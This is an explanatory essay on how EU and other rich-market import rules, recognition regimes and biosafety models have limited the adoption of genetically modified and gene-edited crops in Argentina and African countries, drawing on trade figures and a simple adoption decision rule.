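# How rich countries' technology rules limit what lower-income countries can adopt

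## How rules made in large markets reach other countries

Governments of lower-income countries, meaning those that the World Bank classes as low- or middle-income, decide under their own laws which seeds, medicines and digital systems people may use. Foreign rules influence many of these decisions because the countries cannot easily replace their trade with the economies that make the rules, mainly the European Union and the United States, and increasingly China. In November 2026, for example, Argentina's agriculture secretariat approved a soybean genetically modified to resist insects and tolerate herbicides. It made the sale conditional on EU authorisation, as El Litoral reported in *Autorizan una nueva soja transgénica resistente a insectos y herbicidas* (2026). Argentine farmers must therefore wait for the seed until European regulators agree to let the harvest in.

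Argentina had done much the same with wheat six years earlier. In October 2020 it became the first country to approve a genetically modified wheat for commercial growing, according to Ontario Grain Farmer's *The problem with GM wheat is not the science* (2026). The wheat carries HB4, a drought-tolerance trait that the Argentine company Bioceres derived from a sunflower gene. Argentina's biotechnology commission judged its environmental risks substantially the same as those of ordinary wheat, and the food safety service judged the grain as safe to eat. But the officials in charge of agricultural markets objected because Brazil, the main foreign buyer of Argentine wheat, had not approved it. The government therefore authorised the wheat and, in the same resolution, barred the applicant from selling it until Brazil granted an import permit (Ministerio de Agricultura, Ganadería y Pesca, *Autoriza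 comercialización trigo solicitada por la firma INDEAR S.A*, 2020). Brazil's biosafety commission cleared the flour in November 2021, and the ministry's *Resolución 27/2022* (2022) lifted the bar the following May, nineteen months after the approval.

Brazil is a middle-income country, but losing it as a buyer would have hurt Argentina's wheat exports more than losing any other. For this kind of influence, a buyer's share of the trade in a product matters more than its wealth.

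### Four routes

Both Argentine cases depended on conditions set by buyers. These conditions can come from governments or private firms. The EU has zero tolerance for modified varieties it has not approved, so a trace in a cargo can cause as much trouble as a shipload. Santiago del Solar, a grain producer who was chief of staff to Argentina's agriculture minister from 2017 to 2019, told Ontario Grain Farmer that the grain trader Cargill requires him to guarantee that the wheat he delivers contains no modified grain. The exporting country can still legally grow what it likes, but it loses sales if it grows varieties that buyers reject.

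Rules also reach other countries when a foreign authority grants or withholds recognition. The European Commission can find that a country protects personal data well enough for companies to send it there without further safeguards. Drug regulators with small staffs rely on the assessments of larger foreign ones, and many donors buy only medicines that the World Health Organization has checked. Countries and products without recognition may still manage, but with more paperwork, more delay or less money.

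Limits on supply can keep a technology out of a country even when its government approves it. The United States requires licences to export certain advanced AI chips, so a country that would welcome them may not get them. A firm may also choose not to sell in a small market when serving it would cost more than the firm expects to earn there.

Finally, a government may bind itself by treaty. Since October 2025 the United States has signed bilateral Agreements on Reciprocal Trade, in which the partner promises to change its own rules in exchange for tariff terms. A later government that withdraws the promise risks losing what the country got in return.

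### The Brussels Effect

The best-known theory, which the legal scholar Anu Bradford (2012) set out in *The Brussels Effect*, mostly explains the first route. She argued that the EU sets standards for much of the world without asking other governments to agree. In the de facto form of this effect, companies that must meet EU rules to sell in Europe find it cheaper to follow them everywhere. In the de jure form, governments write EU-style rules into their own law. Exporters often push for this because, having paid to comply, they want their domestic competitors to bear the same cost. In *The European Union in a globalised world*, Bradford (2021) added a more benign reason. EU rules are detailed and available in many languages, so a country with few trained regulators can save work by borrowing them.

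*Exporting Standards* (Bradford, 2014) describes the pressure on firms to follow a large market's rules as "involuntary incentives" rather than coercion. A firm would prefer another rule but would lose too much by leaving the market. One jurisdiction's rule becomes the global rule only if five conditions hold at once.

- The market must be large relative to the exporter's other outlets. This fails when exporters can sell elsewhere. EU rules on recycling old vehicles hardly touched American carmakers, who sold almost no cars in Europe, while Japanese and Korean makers adapted.
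- The jurisdiction needs regulatory capacity, meaning the expertise to write rules and the power to shut out firms that break them. This fails when a market outgrows its regulators, as Bradford thought many Asian markets had in 2014.
- Its standards must be the strictest. This fails wherever somebody else's are stricter, as American rules on corporate governance were after the Enron scandal.
- The rules must apply to something that cannot move away. Consumers stay put; capital does not, so a European tax on financial transactions could send the trading to other financial centres.
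- Firms must be unable, or unwilling, to split their product by market. This fails when separate versions are cheap. Film distributors sold DVDs with different regional codes for years.

If only the last condition fails, the EU still controls what enters Europe, but the firm sells something else to everyone else.

A farmer could grow approved maize for Europe and modified maize for other customers, but keeping them apart requires separate fields, protection against drifting pollen, separate machinery, storage and shipping containers, and a way to trace each trait from farm to buyer. Bradford reports that some American farmers gave up on this and planted only varieties that the EU had approved. Bioceres has put its HB4 trait into soybeans on only 2,500 hectares, under a scheme in which the growers never own the seed. In spring 2026 the EU's food alert system nonetheless flagged several shipments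 of soymeal from Argentina and Brazil for containing HB4. The head of Argentina's chamber of grain exporters says the laboratory's test picks up a different trait. The Dutch food safety authority answers that it sequenced HB4 specifically, and the dispute remains open. If the Dutch are right, the trait escaped from a planting managed far more closely than ordinary commercial farming.

### A decision rule for the adopting government

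Bradford's theory is about firms that choose a production standard. A government deciding on a seed faces a related calculation, which a simple rule can express: adopt when

B > C + pL

B is the gain at home. C is the cost of complying with the foreign rule or of segregation. p is the probability of losing the foreign market, and L is the value lost if that happens, after the country has sold what it can elsewhere. Bradford's conditions affect C, p and L. A larger market with fewer alternatives raises L, a product that is hard to split raises C, and a capable and strict regulator raises p. C and p are also linked, because spending more on segregation lowers the chance that a cargo is rejected.

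HB4 wheat gives a rough sense of scale. Trials in 29 field environments in the Argentine Pampas found an average yield advantage of 8 per cent, and about 13 per cent where drought is common. Farmers have planted about 50,000 hectares since the approval. If a hectare gives three tonnes, the 8 per cent advantage adds 12,000 tonnes. Brazil took nearly half of the 8.4 million tonnes that Argentina exported in the first ten months of 2021, according to EcoAméricas' *Argentina hoping way now clear to sell GM wheat* (2021). If Argentina sold those 4 million tonnes elsewhere at a 10 per cent discount, L would be worth 400,000 tonnes of wheat. Even with C at zero, adoption would then be worthwhile only if p were below 3 per cent.

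The three tonnes and the 10 per cent are assumptions, and either could be far from the true figure. B may also be smaller than the trials suggest: Matías Kugler, a farmer and early investor in Bioceres, found that the HB4 varieties could not compete with the best commercial ones. Whatever the exact figures, B grows with the area planted, while L depends on the whole export trade, all of which a small planting can put at risk under zero tolerance. At a million hectares, the same calculation would justify planting with a p of up to 60 per cent, though p would presumably rise with the area. A foreign rule is therefore the greatest obstacle to the first plantings, when few farmers would benefit but all exporters would be exposed to losses. This also helps to explain why seed companies and grain traders in the same country disagree over a crop.

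Canada's flax industry suffered a loss of this kind in 2009, when traces of an unauthorised genetically modified flax turned up in a shipment bound for Europe, which at the time bought 68 per cent of Canada's flax exports. The European market effectively closed, costing the industry an estimated $29.1 million, and Canada tested every flax shipment bound for Europe until May 2026.

Governments can't know p in advance, so they act on their estimate of it. Argentina's ministry acted as though a Brazilian permit would be enough. The grain exchange in Rosario, the Bolsa de Comercio de Rosario (2021), thought this naive, because Brazil took only 45 per cent of Argentine wheat exports and the rest went to more than fifty destinations. A permit also didn't oblige Brazilian mills to buy the wheat, and the country's wheat industry association had said that 90 per cent of mills were ready to stop purchases.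 El Cronista's *Molineros de Brasil rechazan aprobación del trigo transgénico de la argentina Bioceres* reports that, after the regulator approved the wheat, millers still objected that it had not looked closely enough at the market and at consumers. A government that overestimates p is less likely to discover its mistake, because it forgoes the crop and never learns that its customers would have accepted it.

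### What World Trade Organization law permits

An exporting country could also try to have the foreign rule struck down, but World Trade Organization (WTO) law gives it few grounds, as Sinopoli and Purnhagen (2016) argue in *Reversed Harmonization or Horizontalization of EU Standards?*. The WTO agreement on sanitary and phytosanitary measures covers rules on food safety and on animal and plant health. Another agreement covers technical regulations and standards more broadly, and forbids discrimination and unnecessary obstacles to trade. A government's rules are presumed lawful if they follow international standards, which for food come from an intergovernmental body, the Codex Alimentarius Commission. The government may set stricter rules if it has a scientific justification, treats its trading partners alike and does not use health as a cover for protecting its own producers. In 2003 the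 United States, Canada and Argentina challenged the EU's halt on approving genetically modified crops, which lasted from June 1999 to August 2003. The panel found in 2006 that the halt breached the duty to complete approval procedures without "undue delay", but it did not rule on whether modified crops are dangerous or whether the EU had based its policy on a risk assessment. The EU thus had to decide on applications, but could still refuse them if it could justify doing so. Cases are also expensive to bring, especially for developing countries, and the agreements bind governments, so they offer no obvious remedy against a mill that declines to buy.

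### Constraint, influence and free imitation

A lower-income country can end up with the same rule as the EU, or without a technology that the EU restricts, through constraint, influence or free imitation. Under constraint, the government would have chosen otherwise, but changed its decision because it risked losing a market, a flow of data, a supply or a tariff concession. In terms of the decision rule, B is more than adoption would have cost without the foreign rule, but less than C + pL. Influence changes what officials want or believe. Foreign agencies, donors, companies or campaigners offer training, money, draft laws or arguments, and the country loses little by refusing. In free imitation, officials look abroad for a rule that suits them and copy it.

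A count of similar privacy laws does not separate those adopted under outside constraint from those that were borrowed or had local origins. Berggren (2025), in *The GDPR and International Trade*, a study for Sweden's National Board of Trade, cites a count of more than 160 countries with data privacy laws and reads it as a sign of the de jure Brussels Effect of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Boshe and Goberna Caride describe more mixed histories in *Is the Brussels Effect Creating a New Legal Order*. Mauritius amended its law partly to comply with the GDPR in good time, which comes close to constraint, though its data protection office also wanted to give people more control over their data. Nigerian rules make the GDPR and its case law persuasive wherever Nigeria's own text has a gap, which looks more like borrowing. Several Latin American countries already had their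 own right, *habeas data*, which lets citizens see, correct or delete what others hold on them. It grew out of families' searches for relatives who had disappeared under military regimes. Guatemala put it in its constitution in 1985 and Brazil in 1988, before the EU adopted its first data protection directive in 1995.

Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, offers an alternative to Bradford's account in which imitation plays the larger part. In this account, regulators facing the same uncertain problem watch one another's results and copy selectively, and the EU learns from others as well as teaching them. Crum thinks this describes the likely reach of the EU's AI Act better than the Brussels Effect does. He treats the two accounts as points on a spectrum, which seems right, since a government may copy a rule it admires and also value the market access.

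Some kinds of evidence help to separate the cases. Argentina's wheat is an unusually clear instance of constraint because the domestic agencies had cleared the crop, the ministry gave Brazil's market as its reason for holding it back, and it released the crop once Brazil had agreed. Few decisions are documented this well. Without such records, researchers can compare countries that differ in what they stand to lose. If a country that sells almost nothing to Europe bans the same crop as one that sells a great deal, fear of losing the European market cannot explain both bans.

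## European import rules and genetically modified crops in Africa

The EU buys more of Africa's farm exports than any other market, and many African governments have followed its cautious approach to genetically modified crops. In *Can GMOs Deliver for Africa?*, Elliott and Madan (2016) found only three countries south of the Sahara that let farmers grow them: South Africa, Sudan and Burkina Faso. If fear of losing European customers explains this, African exporters should have substantial sales to Europe at risk, which can be checked using trade records from the early 2000s.

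### A shipment of maize

Maize from a country where some farmers plant genetically modified seed may enter the EU only if the EU has authorised every modified variety in the shipment. The EU authorises varieties one by one, and in 2016 its register listed 58, of crops such as maize, cotton and soybeans. To add a variety, a company has to submit a risk assessment and a laboratory method for detecting it.

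When EU member states disagree about an application for a genetically modified product, the European Commission asks the European Food Safety Authority for a scientific opinion and puts a draft decision to a committee of the member states. If the committee can't reach the required majority, the draft goes to the Council of Ministers, and if ministers don't act within three months, the Commission can adopt it alone (Paarlberg 2006, *Toward a Regional Policy on GMO Crops among COMESA/ASARECA Countries*). The EU approved 18 modified products between 1995 and 1998, after which Austria, France, Italy and others began to object to every new one. Some governments also banned products that the EU had already approved, and kept the bans after EU scientific committees had rejected their reasons.

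A genetically modified (GM) variety can be on sale in the exporting country for years before the EU decides whether to allow its import. In 1998 the EU stopped importing bulk American maize because American farmers were growing some varieties that it had not yet approved. Paarlberg (2006), in *Are genetically modified (GM) crops a commercial risk for Africa?*, estimates that this cost American exporters $250 million a year. In the same year, Argentina decided to approve no new variety until the EU had authorised its import. The EU's delays did not reflect evidence of harm. Elliott and Madan cite two reviews of EU-funded work, covering more than 130 projects over 25 years, which concluded that GM crops are not in themselves riskier than conventionally bred ones.

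A cargo can enter the EU if the EU has authorised every modified crop in it, but it must be labelled if its modified content exceeds 0.9 per cent. Paarlberg's 2003 essay *Reinvigorating Genetically Modified Crops*, in Issues in Science and Technology, explains the labelling and tracing rules that the EU was then adopting. The labelling rule covers food and animal feed, including processed products in which laboratories can no longer detect modified material. Because tests can't enforce the rule for those processed products, each firm in the chain has to record where a modified product came from and where it went. Under these rules, EU countries import about 30 million tonnes of modified maize and soy a year for livestock, according to AgroPages' *If Africa adopts biotech crops, will anti-GMO Europe retaliate* (2019).

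The 0.9 per cent allowance applies only to varieties that the EU has authorised, and the tolerance for all others is zero. Sunday Akile Igu, a legal officer at the African Biosafety Network of Expertise, told AgroPages that if Uganda had a modified banana, the threshold would allow a little of it to mix into the country's banana exports to Europe. That would be true only after the EU had authorised the modified banana.

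### The cost of keeping crops apart

In a cargo of 30,000 tonnes, the 0.9 per cent threshold is 270 tonnes, or nine lorries of 30 tonnes each. An exporter who takes reasonable care can probably stay under that. But if the modified variety is not authorised, a single lorry-load, or even the dust it leaves in a silo, gives the port grounds to refuse the whole ship. Each store, mill and vehicle that handles both kinds of maize adds a chance of mixing. Much of the cost of keeping them apart is fixed, because the grain trade needs separate stores, tests and records whether modified maize covers 1 per cent of the fields or half of them. Farmers who never planted it also have to prove that they didn't.

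Maize also moves between African countries through informal trade, often as kernels that farmers could plant. If one government approves a modified variety, that variety may soon be growing in neighbouring countries that have not approved it. Those countries could try to close their borders, but that would interrupt ordinary food trade and perhaps emergency aid.

Private buyers can also refuse imports that the law allows. The EU did not require labels on meat from animals given genetically modified feed, although France wanted them. A European importer still refused Namibian beef because the cattle had eaten modified maize from South Africa. European importers also refused a shipment of soy sauce from Shanghai because the American soybeans in it might have been modified. China then slowed its own approvals of modified maize, soybeans and rice.

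Namibia had approved no modified crop when it lost the beef sale. A government that allows no modified crops to be grown can still lose customers over imported feed. In the decision rule B > C + pL, p should therefore stand only for the extra risk that adoption adds, since some of the risk exists either way.

### Zambia's refusal of food aid

In 2002 a severe drought left 2.5 million Zambians hungry and at risk of famine. The United Nations World Food Programme offered American maize, which it had been distributing in Zambia and elsewhere in Africa since 1996. In August the Zambian government refused it because some of it might be genetically modified. Zimbabwe, Mozambique, Malawi and Lesotho restricted whole grain but would accept the maize if it was milled, and Swaziland accepted it without conditions. Zambia refused even milled maize, and confirmed its decision in November.

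The World Food Programme replaced most of the shipments with unmodified maize from Tanzania and South Africa, but conditions worsened before it did. In January 2003, about 6,000 hungry people in one town overpowered an armed police officer and looted a store of American maize after hearing that the government was about to send it out of the country.

Paarlberg attributes African caution about modified crops to fears about food safety, the environment and exports. The governments that refused whole grain in 2002 mainly cited the risk to exports. The worry was that farmers might plant the kernels, that European importers might then stop regarding the country as free of modified crops, and that sales of maize, or of meat from animals that had eaten it, might suffer. Milled maize can't grow, so milling removes both this worry and the environmental one. The neighbours' demand for milling is therefore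 consistent with the reason they gave.

Zambia more likely refused milled genetically modified maize out of fear for people's health than because of European import rules. Before confirming the ban, a team of government experts consulted outside organisations, including European groups that campaigned against the technology. The team also heard from the British Medical Association, which had no evidence of harm but maintained its 1999 view that modified foods needed more testing. American officials asked the EU and the World Health Organization to reassure Zambia. The EU at first replied that the matter was between Zambia and the United States, and the head of the World Health Organization would say only that the maize was "not likely" to present a risk.

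This account comes from an essay in which Paarlberg urges Washington to promote modified crops, and it may overstate the campaigners' influence. But the difference over milling doesn't depend on his view of them. Limits imposed by a foreign market can explain what Malawi or Mozambique did. Zambia's decision looks more like a result of influence, since European organisations helped shape what its officials believed about the food.

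### How much trade was exposed

Paarlberg then tried to estimate how much of Africa's exports nervous buyers might refuse. He used United Nations data on what 16 countries in eastern and southern Africa exported in 2003, and drew up a deliberately long list of "possibly GM" products. The list includes every food or feed crop that some country had approved in modified form, including maize, soybeans, potatoes, tomatoes and papaya. It also includes all live animals, meat and dairy products, because the animals might have eaten modified feed, and honey, because the bees might have visited modified plants. He included the oil and cake made from cotton seed but left out cotton fibre, because even the wariest European importers were willing to buy fibre from modified plants. He also left out coffee, tea, cocoa, sugar, bananas and green beans, because nobody sold modified versions of them.

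In 14 of the 16 countries, these products made up less than 10 per cent of farm exports. Most did not go to Europe, and nine countries sent at least 80 per cent of them to other African countries outside the Arab world. Paarlberg concluded that only Egypt had reason to fear losing around 10 per cent of its farm exports, and called the risk to the others "vanishingly small".

The possible losses were small for Tanzania, which exported $408 million of farm goods in 2003. About $23 million of these were possibly GM. Europe bought 6 per cent of that $23 million, about $1.4 million. Asia and the Arab world, where Paarlberg thought buyers might also object, bought another 5 per cent. If all these customers had stopped buying the possibly GM goods, Tanzania would have lost about $2.5 million, or 0.6 per cent of its farm exports.

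The decision rule also needs a figure for the gain. After the food aid dispute, the Common Market for Eastern and Southern Africa (COMESA), a trade bloc of 20 countries, started a study of modified crops. Paarlberg's policy paper for COMESA reports the results for six countries. The researchers estimated how much cotton and maize land would switch to Bt varieties, which carry a soil bacterium's gene for a protein that kills certain insects. They then used this to estimate how much more farmers would earn each year, five to ten years after approval. The table compares those gains with the sales each country would lose if all European importers refused everything on the list. Figures are in millions of dollars, and the export data are from 2003, or 2002 for Zambia.

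| Country | All farm exports | "Possibly GM" exports to Europe | Yearly gain to farmers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt | 938 | 37.7 | 17.0 |
| Ethiopia | 450 | 0.04 | 2.5 |
| Kenya | 1,291 | 0.03 | 5.9 |
| Tanzania | 408 | 1.5 | 7.2 |
| Uganda | 116 | 0.01 | 2.7 |
| Zambia | 119 | 0.2 | 3.9 |

For Tanzania, B is $7.2 million and L is $1.5 million, or $2.5 million with the Asian and Arab buyers included. Even if refusal is certain (p = 1) and L is the larger figure, adoption is worthwhile as long as testing, tracing and regulation cost less than about $4.7 million a year. L does not account for selling the refused crops to other customers, which would reduce the loss. For Zambia, the European sales at risk were about $200,000 a year, a twentieth of what its farmers could gain.

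A European refusal would cost Egypt more than twice what its farmers would gain from modified crops, so adoption makes sense only if the chance of a refusal is below 45 per cent. If Arab buyers might refuse as well, the limit falls to about 22 per cent. Potatoes made up $44 million of the $80 million that Egypt had at risk, and Paarlberg thinks this helps to explain why it resisted an early American aid project to develop modified potatoes. The worry was reasonable, since even farmers in the United States stopped growing modified potatoes after fast-food chains decided not to sell them.

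Adoption also looks riskier for Ethiopia on this test than in Paarlberg's summary, which compares possible losses with total exports. Ethiopia's possibly GM exports were only 2 per cent of the total, but almost all of them, about $9.6 million, went to Arab countries. With a gain of $2.5 million, adoption would be justified only if p were below 26 per cent.

For most of the 16 countries, the trade most at risk was with their neighbours. Tanzania sold 85 per cent of its possibly GM products, worth nearly $20 million, to other African countries. If those countries all closed their borders at once, the loss would be almost three times the estimated gain. Paarlberg concludes that African governments could manage most of the risk themselves by agreeing on common rules for cross-border trade.

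Namibia and Sudan stand out in his data because 39 and 38 per cent of their farm exports were possibly GM, mainly because of animals. Namibia exported cattle, sheep, goats and meat, but only $2 million of maize, and 99 per cent of its listed products went to African countries outside the Arab world. The data include no exports to Europe, even though a European importer turned away Namibian beef. Perhaps the trade was tiny that year, or customs officials recorded it elsewhere. Sudan's listed exports all went to Arab countries and were nearly all live animals, chiefly sheep and camels, which were unlikely to have eaten maize or soy. Sudan later approved Bt cotton, a modified crop, despite its high figure.

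AgroPages reports higher losses from the COMESA study's pessimistic case, in which Kenya would lose 1.1 per cent of its export value, Tanzania 6.2 per cent and Uganda 6.5 per cent. These figures are close to the shares of each country's farm exports, to all destinations, that Paarlberg lists as possibly GM. They therefore seem to be the losses if buyers everywhere, including in other African countries, refused those exports. If only European buyers refused them, the loss would be below 1 per cent in all three countries.

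### Modelling the whole economy

Tables of exports leave out consumers' gains from cheaper food. Anderson and Jackson (2004) included these gains in *Implications of genetically modified food technology policies for Sub-Saharan Africa*, a World Bank working paper, by using GTAP, a computer model of the world economy. The model links what each region produces, consumes and trades, so a researcher can change one assumption, such as a crop's yield or a ban on imports, and calculate how prices and incomes adjust everywhere.

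Researchers using models found that sub-Saharan Africa stood to gain a great deal from genetically modified crops and that Europe's import barriers reduced the gain only slightly. They also modelled what happens if African governments ban imports of modified crops to keep their access to Europe. African farmers earn a little more from European sales, but African consumers lose far more than that because the ban also shields the farmers from competition at home. Biofortified's *Developing countries would not gain if they imposed bans* (2010) reports that later modelling, which included Asia, also found that the EU's restrictions reduced the benefits only very slightly.

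The size of the gains in the African model is somewhat doubtful. The largest gains came from wheat and rice with added nutrients, such as golden rice, which contains extra vitamin A. The model assumed golden rice would make unskilled workers healthier. Twelve years later, Elliott and Madan reported that it was still not on the market, partly because its yields had been disappointing. The finding about import bans is more reliable because it depends on the ordinary effect of shutting out cheaper grain. According to ISAAA's *Evaluation of GM Crop Trade Barriers in East African Countries* (2013), a review of East African trade barriers by John Komen and David Wafula also links import restrictions to higher staple food prices. ISAAA promotes modified crops and has industry backing.

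### What current trade leaves out

Even if these estimates are right, governments may have had reason to be careful. Paarlberg assumes that buyers would refuse only products that might contain modified material or come from animals that had eaten it. But the beef importer had already gone beyond what the law required, and a supermarket might go further and drop a country's vegetables because shoppers associated the country with modified crops. Kenya exported $1.3 billion of farm goods in 2003. A 2 per cent chance of losing a quarter of those sales would be enough to outweigh a gain of $5.9 million from adoption.

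The best evidence, from South Africa, suggests that a country can grow genetically modified crops and keep its farm exports to Europe. South Africa approved modified maize in the 1990s and later added modified cotton and soybeans. Europe went on buying almost half of its farm exports, and its sales of fruit, vegetables and other unmodified goods did not fall, according to an ISAAA report cited by AgroPages. South African exporters kept modified and unmodified crops apart for buyers who asked for it, which poorer countries with less storage and fewer laboratories might struggle to do. Separating crops would not satisfy buyers who refused all produce from a country that grew modified crops, but few buyers seem to have done so.

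The 2003 trade data may also be unrepresentative because they follow a severe drought in southern Africa. Zimbabwe, once a significant maize exporter, sold only $8 million of maize and maize products that year. Elliott and Madan repeated the exercise with data from 2011 to 2014 and reached the same conclusion. By then cocoa, fruit and nuts, coffee, tea, spices, tobacco and cotton made up $26 billion of sub-Saharan Africa's $35 billion in farm exports, and of these only cotton had a genetically modified version on the market. Europe was also becoming easier to replace as a customer. Among the region's ten largest customers, only Japan's purchases were growing more slowly than Europe's, while China's and India's were growing much faster.

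New crops could put more African exports at risk. Breeders were already working on genetically modified, disease-resistant bananas, and Europe bought $500 million of the nearly $800 million in bananas that Africa exported each year. That is more than 300 times the value of the exports Tanzania had at risk in Europe in 2003. A government that approved such a banana for its own farmers before the EU had authorised it could endanger a large export trade, as Argentina feared would happen with its wheat. Potential export losses in Europe would stay small for maize, cassava, cowpeas and sorghum, which Africans mostly eat themselves or sell to their neighbours.

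Fear of losing European sales could still have held back genetically modified crops, since Zambia's neighbours demanded milling to protect sales worth very little. But the trade figures limit how much a reasonable official could have blamed on Europe's import rules. In early 2016 Kenya still banned imports of modified food, though only about $30,000 of its sales to Europe had been at risk in 2003. Its ban and the court cases that followed had other causes as well.

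### Edited plants and the regulation of June 2026

On 17 June 2026 the EU adopted separate rules for plants that breeders have altered without adding genes from unrelated species. The *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026) covers targeted mutagenesis, which changes a plant's DNA at chosen places, and cisgenesis, which inserts DNA from the same species or from one that breeders can cross with it.

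Category 1 is for plants that could also have arisen in nature or through conventional breeding. A plant qualifies only if its changes stay within set limits:

- Each targeted substitution or insertion may involve up to 20 nucleotides, the units of DNA, while a deletion may be of any length. Each stretch of DNA that codes for a protein may contain at most three such changes.
- DNA from a crossable species must go in as a continuous piece, and it may not interrupt one of the plant's own genes unless the resulting sequence already occurs among plants that breeders can cross.
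- The plant may carry no more than 20 changes for each copy of its basic set of chromosomes. A cooking banana with three copies could carry 60.

The EU will treat a category 1 plant like a conventional plant, without a risk assessment for modified organisms or a label on the food, though seed bags must carry the mark "NGT-1". The breeder must first obtain a declaration that the plant qualifies. When the request comes before marketing, the European Food Safety Authority has 30 working days to check whether the plant meets the criteria, and the Commission then has another 30 to prepare a decision, so the process takes about three months for a complete application. Every other plant made by these two methods falls into category 2, which still requires risk assessment, authorisation, tracing and labelling, although the EU may ask for less data than before.

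The same rules apply to imports. A Kenyan institute that edits a bean for disease resistance could have it cleared for Europe within months, and traces of it in a cargo would then cause no more trouble than traces of any other bean. But someone must apply before the first sale, with DNA sequence data and patent information. Otherwise the bean cannot legally enter Europe, even though it would have qualified. Port laboratories might not detect it, because no test can distinguish an edited plant from a conventional one with the same DNA sequence, so exporters would depend on records of what their farmers had planted. Private buyers can still ask for food without edited plants. Organic farmers may not use edited plants, although the EU will tolerate unavoidable traces in organic goods.

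The regulation entered into force on 16 July 2026 and will apply from 17 July 2028, according to the European Commission. Until then, edited plants remain under the old rules.

Plants with genes from species that breeders can't cross with them stay under the old rules. These include the Bt cotton and Bt maize in the COMESA estimates, and Argentina's HB4 wheat, which has a sunflower gene. Gene editing won't get the traits that farmers have used most into category 1, because the EU also excludes plants altered to tolerate herbicides or to produce a known insecticide. The lighter rules could still help with drought tolerance, disease resistance or better nutrition, if breeders can achieve them with small changes or genes from related plants. An African breeder with European customers therefore has a reason to try editing first, even where a gene from an unrelated species would work better.

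## African biosafety laws and other reasons modified crops were held back

Most African countries sold Europe too little maize, soy or meat for its import rules to explain why so few of them approved modified crops. But Europe could also have influenced them through money and advice. Calestous Juma, a Kenyan-born Harvard professor who once headed the secretariat of the UN Convention on Biological Diversity, made this case to The Independent. In *Europe's GM stance denies Africa the right to feed itself* (Connor, 2013), he said that European money, channelled through the United Nations, had left many African countries with laws that made it hard even to run field trials. He also said that Europe had threatened to stop buying farm goods of any kind from countries that grew modified crops. The article names no country that received such a threat, so this claim is harder to check than the one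 about the laws.

### Who wrote the laws

Most African biosafety laws follow the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, a 2000 treaty on moving living modified organisms across borders. It allows a government to refuse one when the science is uncertain, without having to prove harm. Few African governments had laws to carry it out. In 2001 the UN Environment Programme started a project, with money from the Global Environment Facility, to help countries draft national biosafety frameworks, and more than 100 took part. Each framework had to cover policy, legislation, the handling of applications, enforcement and public participation. Kenya and Uganda were among the first eight countries to get help putting theirs into practice. The Global Environment Facility is funded by the United States as well as Europe, but the United States never joined the Protocol, whose caution is much closer to European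 policy.

African governments did not simply copy EU law. For *Biosafety regulatory frameworks in Kenya, Nigeria, Uganda and Sweden*, Ongu, Olayide and colleagues (2023) read the four countries' laws and interviewed regulators and researchers. Kenya and Nigeria took their definition of a modified organism from the Cartagena Protocol, which covers organisms with a novel combination of genetic material obtained through modern biotechnology. The EU's definition also includes plants that breeders produce by causing random mutations. A 2008 Ugandan policy covers only organisms with artificially inserted genes.

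African biosafety laws most resemble Europe's in having a separate approval system for modified crops. The United States regulates these crops through the agencies and laws that already governed other crops, and most of Latin America followed its more open approach. An African Union model law, which Elliott and Madan count among the main influences on African policy, also stressed precaution. Kenya's labelling rules look European too. ISAAA's *GM Labelling Law in Kenya* describes a cut in the permitted accidental modified content from 5 per cent to 1 per cent, close to the EU's 0.9, with fines of up to 20 million shillings (then $235,300) and prison terms of up to ten years.

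Nigeria in 2021 and Kenya in 2022 published guidelines that exempt gene-edited plants without foreign DNA from the full biosafety assessment, years before the EU adopted its own lighter rules.

### What an applicant has to do

A precautionary law bars a modified crop until the regulator is satisfied that it is safe. In Kenya, a research institute that wants to bring one to farmers has to go through these steps:

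1. The institute's own biosafety committee reviews the proposal and recommends it.
2. The National Biosafety Authority checks that the application is complete and acknowledges it, which starts a clock of 150 days. The clock stops whenever the authority asks for more information.
3. A technical committee and two independent reviewers advise the authority, which decides whether to allow a confined field trial, where researchers must keep the plants and their genes on the site.
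4. After the trials, the institute applies again, for release into the environment. If the authority agrees, the crop goes into the national trials that every new variety must pass before registration.
5. The environment agency must also issue an environmental impact licence.

Three varieties of insect-resistant Bt maize were ready in 2021 but still needed approval from Kenya's cabinet, according to Alliance for Science's *Genetically modified crops in Kenya* (2024). Politicians could therefore block a crop after scientists had finished their work on it.

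Ongu and colleagues compared the rules for field trials, and how often regulators had approved them:

| | Kenya | Nigeria | Uganda | Sweden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time limit for a decision | 150 days | 270 days | 90 working days | 120 days |
| Application fee | $1,395 for five years | $9,360 | $1,800 for one site and one year | about $5,370 for five years |
| Trials approved | 14 (2010–2022) | 4 (2019–2022) | 8 (2006–2016) | 146 (1991–2021) |
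| Releases approved | 3 | 1 | none | decided by the EU |

On paper, Kenya's procedure is cheaper than Sweden's and only a month longer. Nigeria's fee might deter a small institute, but the time limits are too short and the fees too low to explain why modified crops were held back across Africa.

Passing a biosafety law also took years. Kenya drafted its bill in 2005 and enacted it in February 2009, according to ISAAA (2020). Nigeria had guidelines in 1994 but no law until 2015. Uganda's parliament passed a bill in 2017 and a revised one in 2018, but by early 2023 the president had signed neither. Ugandan officials could allow trials under an older science law, but they had approved no modified crop for farmers to grow.

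Juma complained that European-inspired rules were holding back two crops, a Nigerian cowpea that resists the pod borer and a Ugandan banana that resists bacterial wilt. Nigeria approved the cowpea in 2019, four years after it passed a biosafety law based on the Protocol. Uganda, which had no biosafety law in force, had not approved the banana. Donors can be blamed for spreading the idea that a country needs a special law before it can approve a modified crop, but Nigeria's law did give officials the power to approve one.

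### Rival explanations

Robert Paarlberg also blames Europe, despite his own trade figures. In the Berkley Center's *A Discussion with Robert Paarlberg, Wellesley College* (2010), he argued that African regulators had adopted the European system, under which officials must study every hypothetical risk before they approve anything. He called this "a recipe for regulatory paralysis". At the time, Burkina Faso was the only one of some 40 countries in tropical Africa that had approved a modified crop.

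In the same interview he conceded that there was little modified maize to approve. Tropical Africa plants tropical white maize, and companies had put their modified traits into other kinds, mostly yellow hybrids. He pointed out that farmers in Brazil planted modified soybeans, and farmers in India modified cotton, before their governments allowed it. Smugglers brought neither to tropical Africa. If strict laws had been the only obstacle, farmers there would probably have found a way round them too.

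Exporting to Europe does not by itself keep a country from adopting modified crops. Brazil and Argentina planted modified soybeans on a huge scale while selling soy to Europe, which had authorised the main variety for import in 1996. South Africa also adopted modified crops and kept its European customers. Unlike its neighbours, it wrote its own biosafety law in 1997, before the Protocol existed, and it has large commercial farms that buy new seed every year. Its example can't show whether the law or the farms mattered more.

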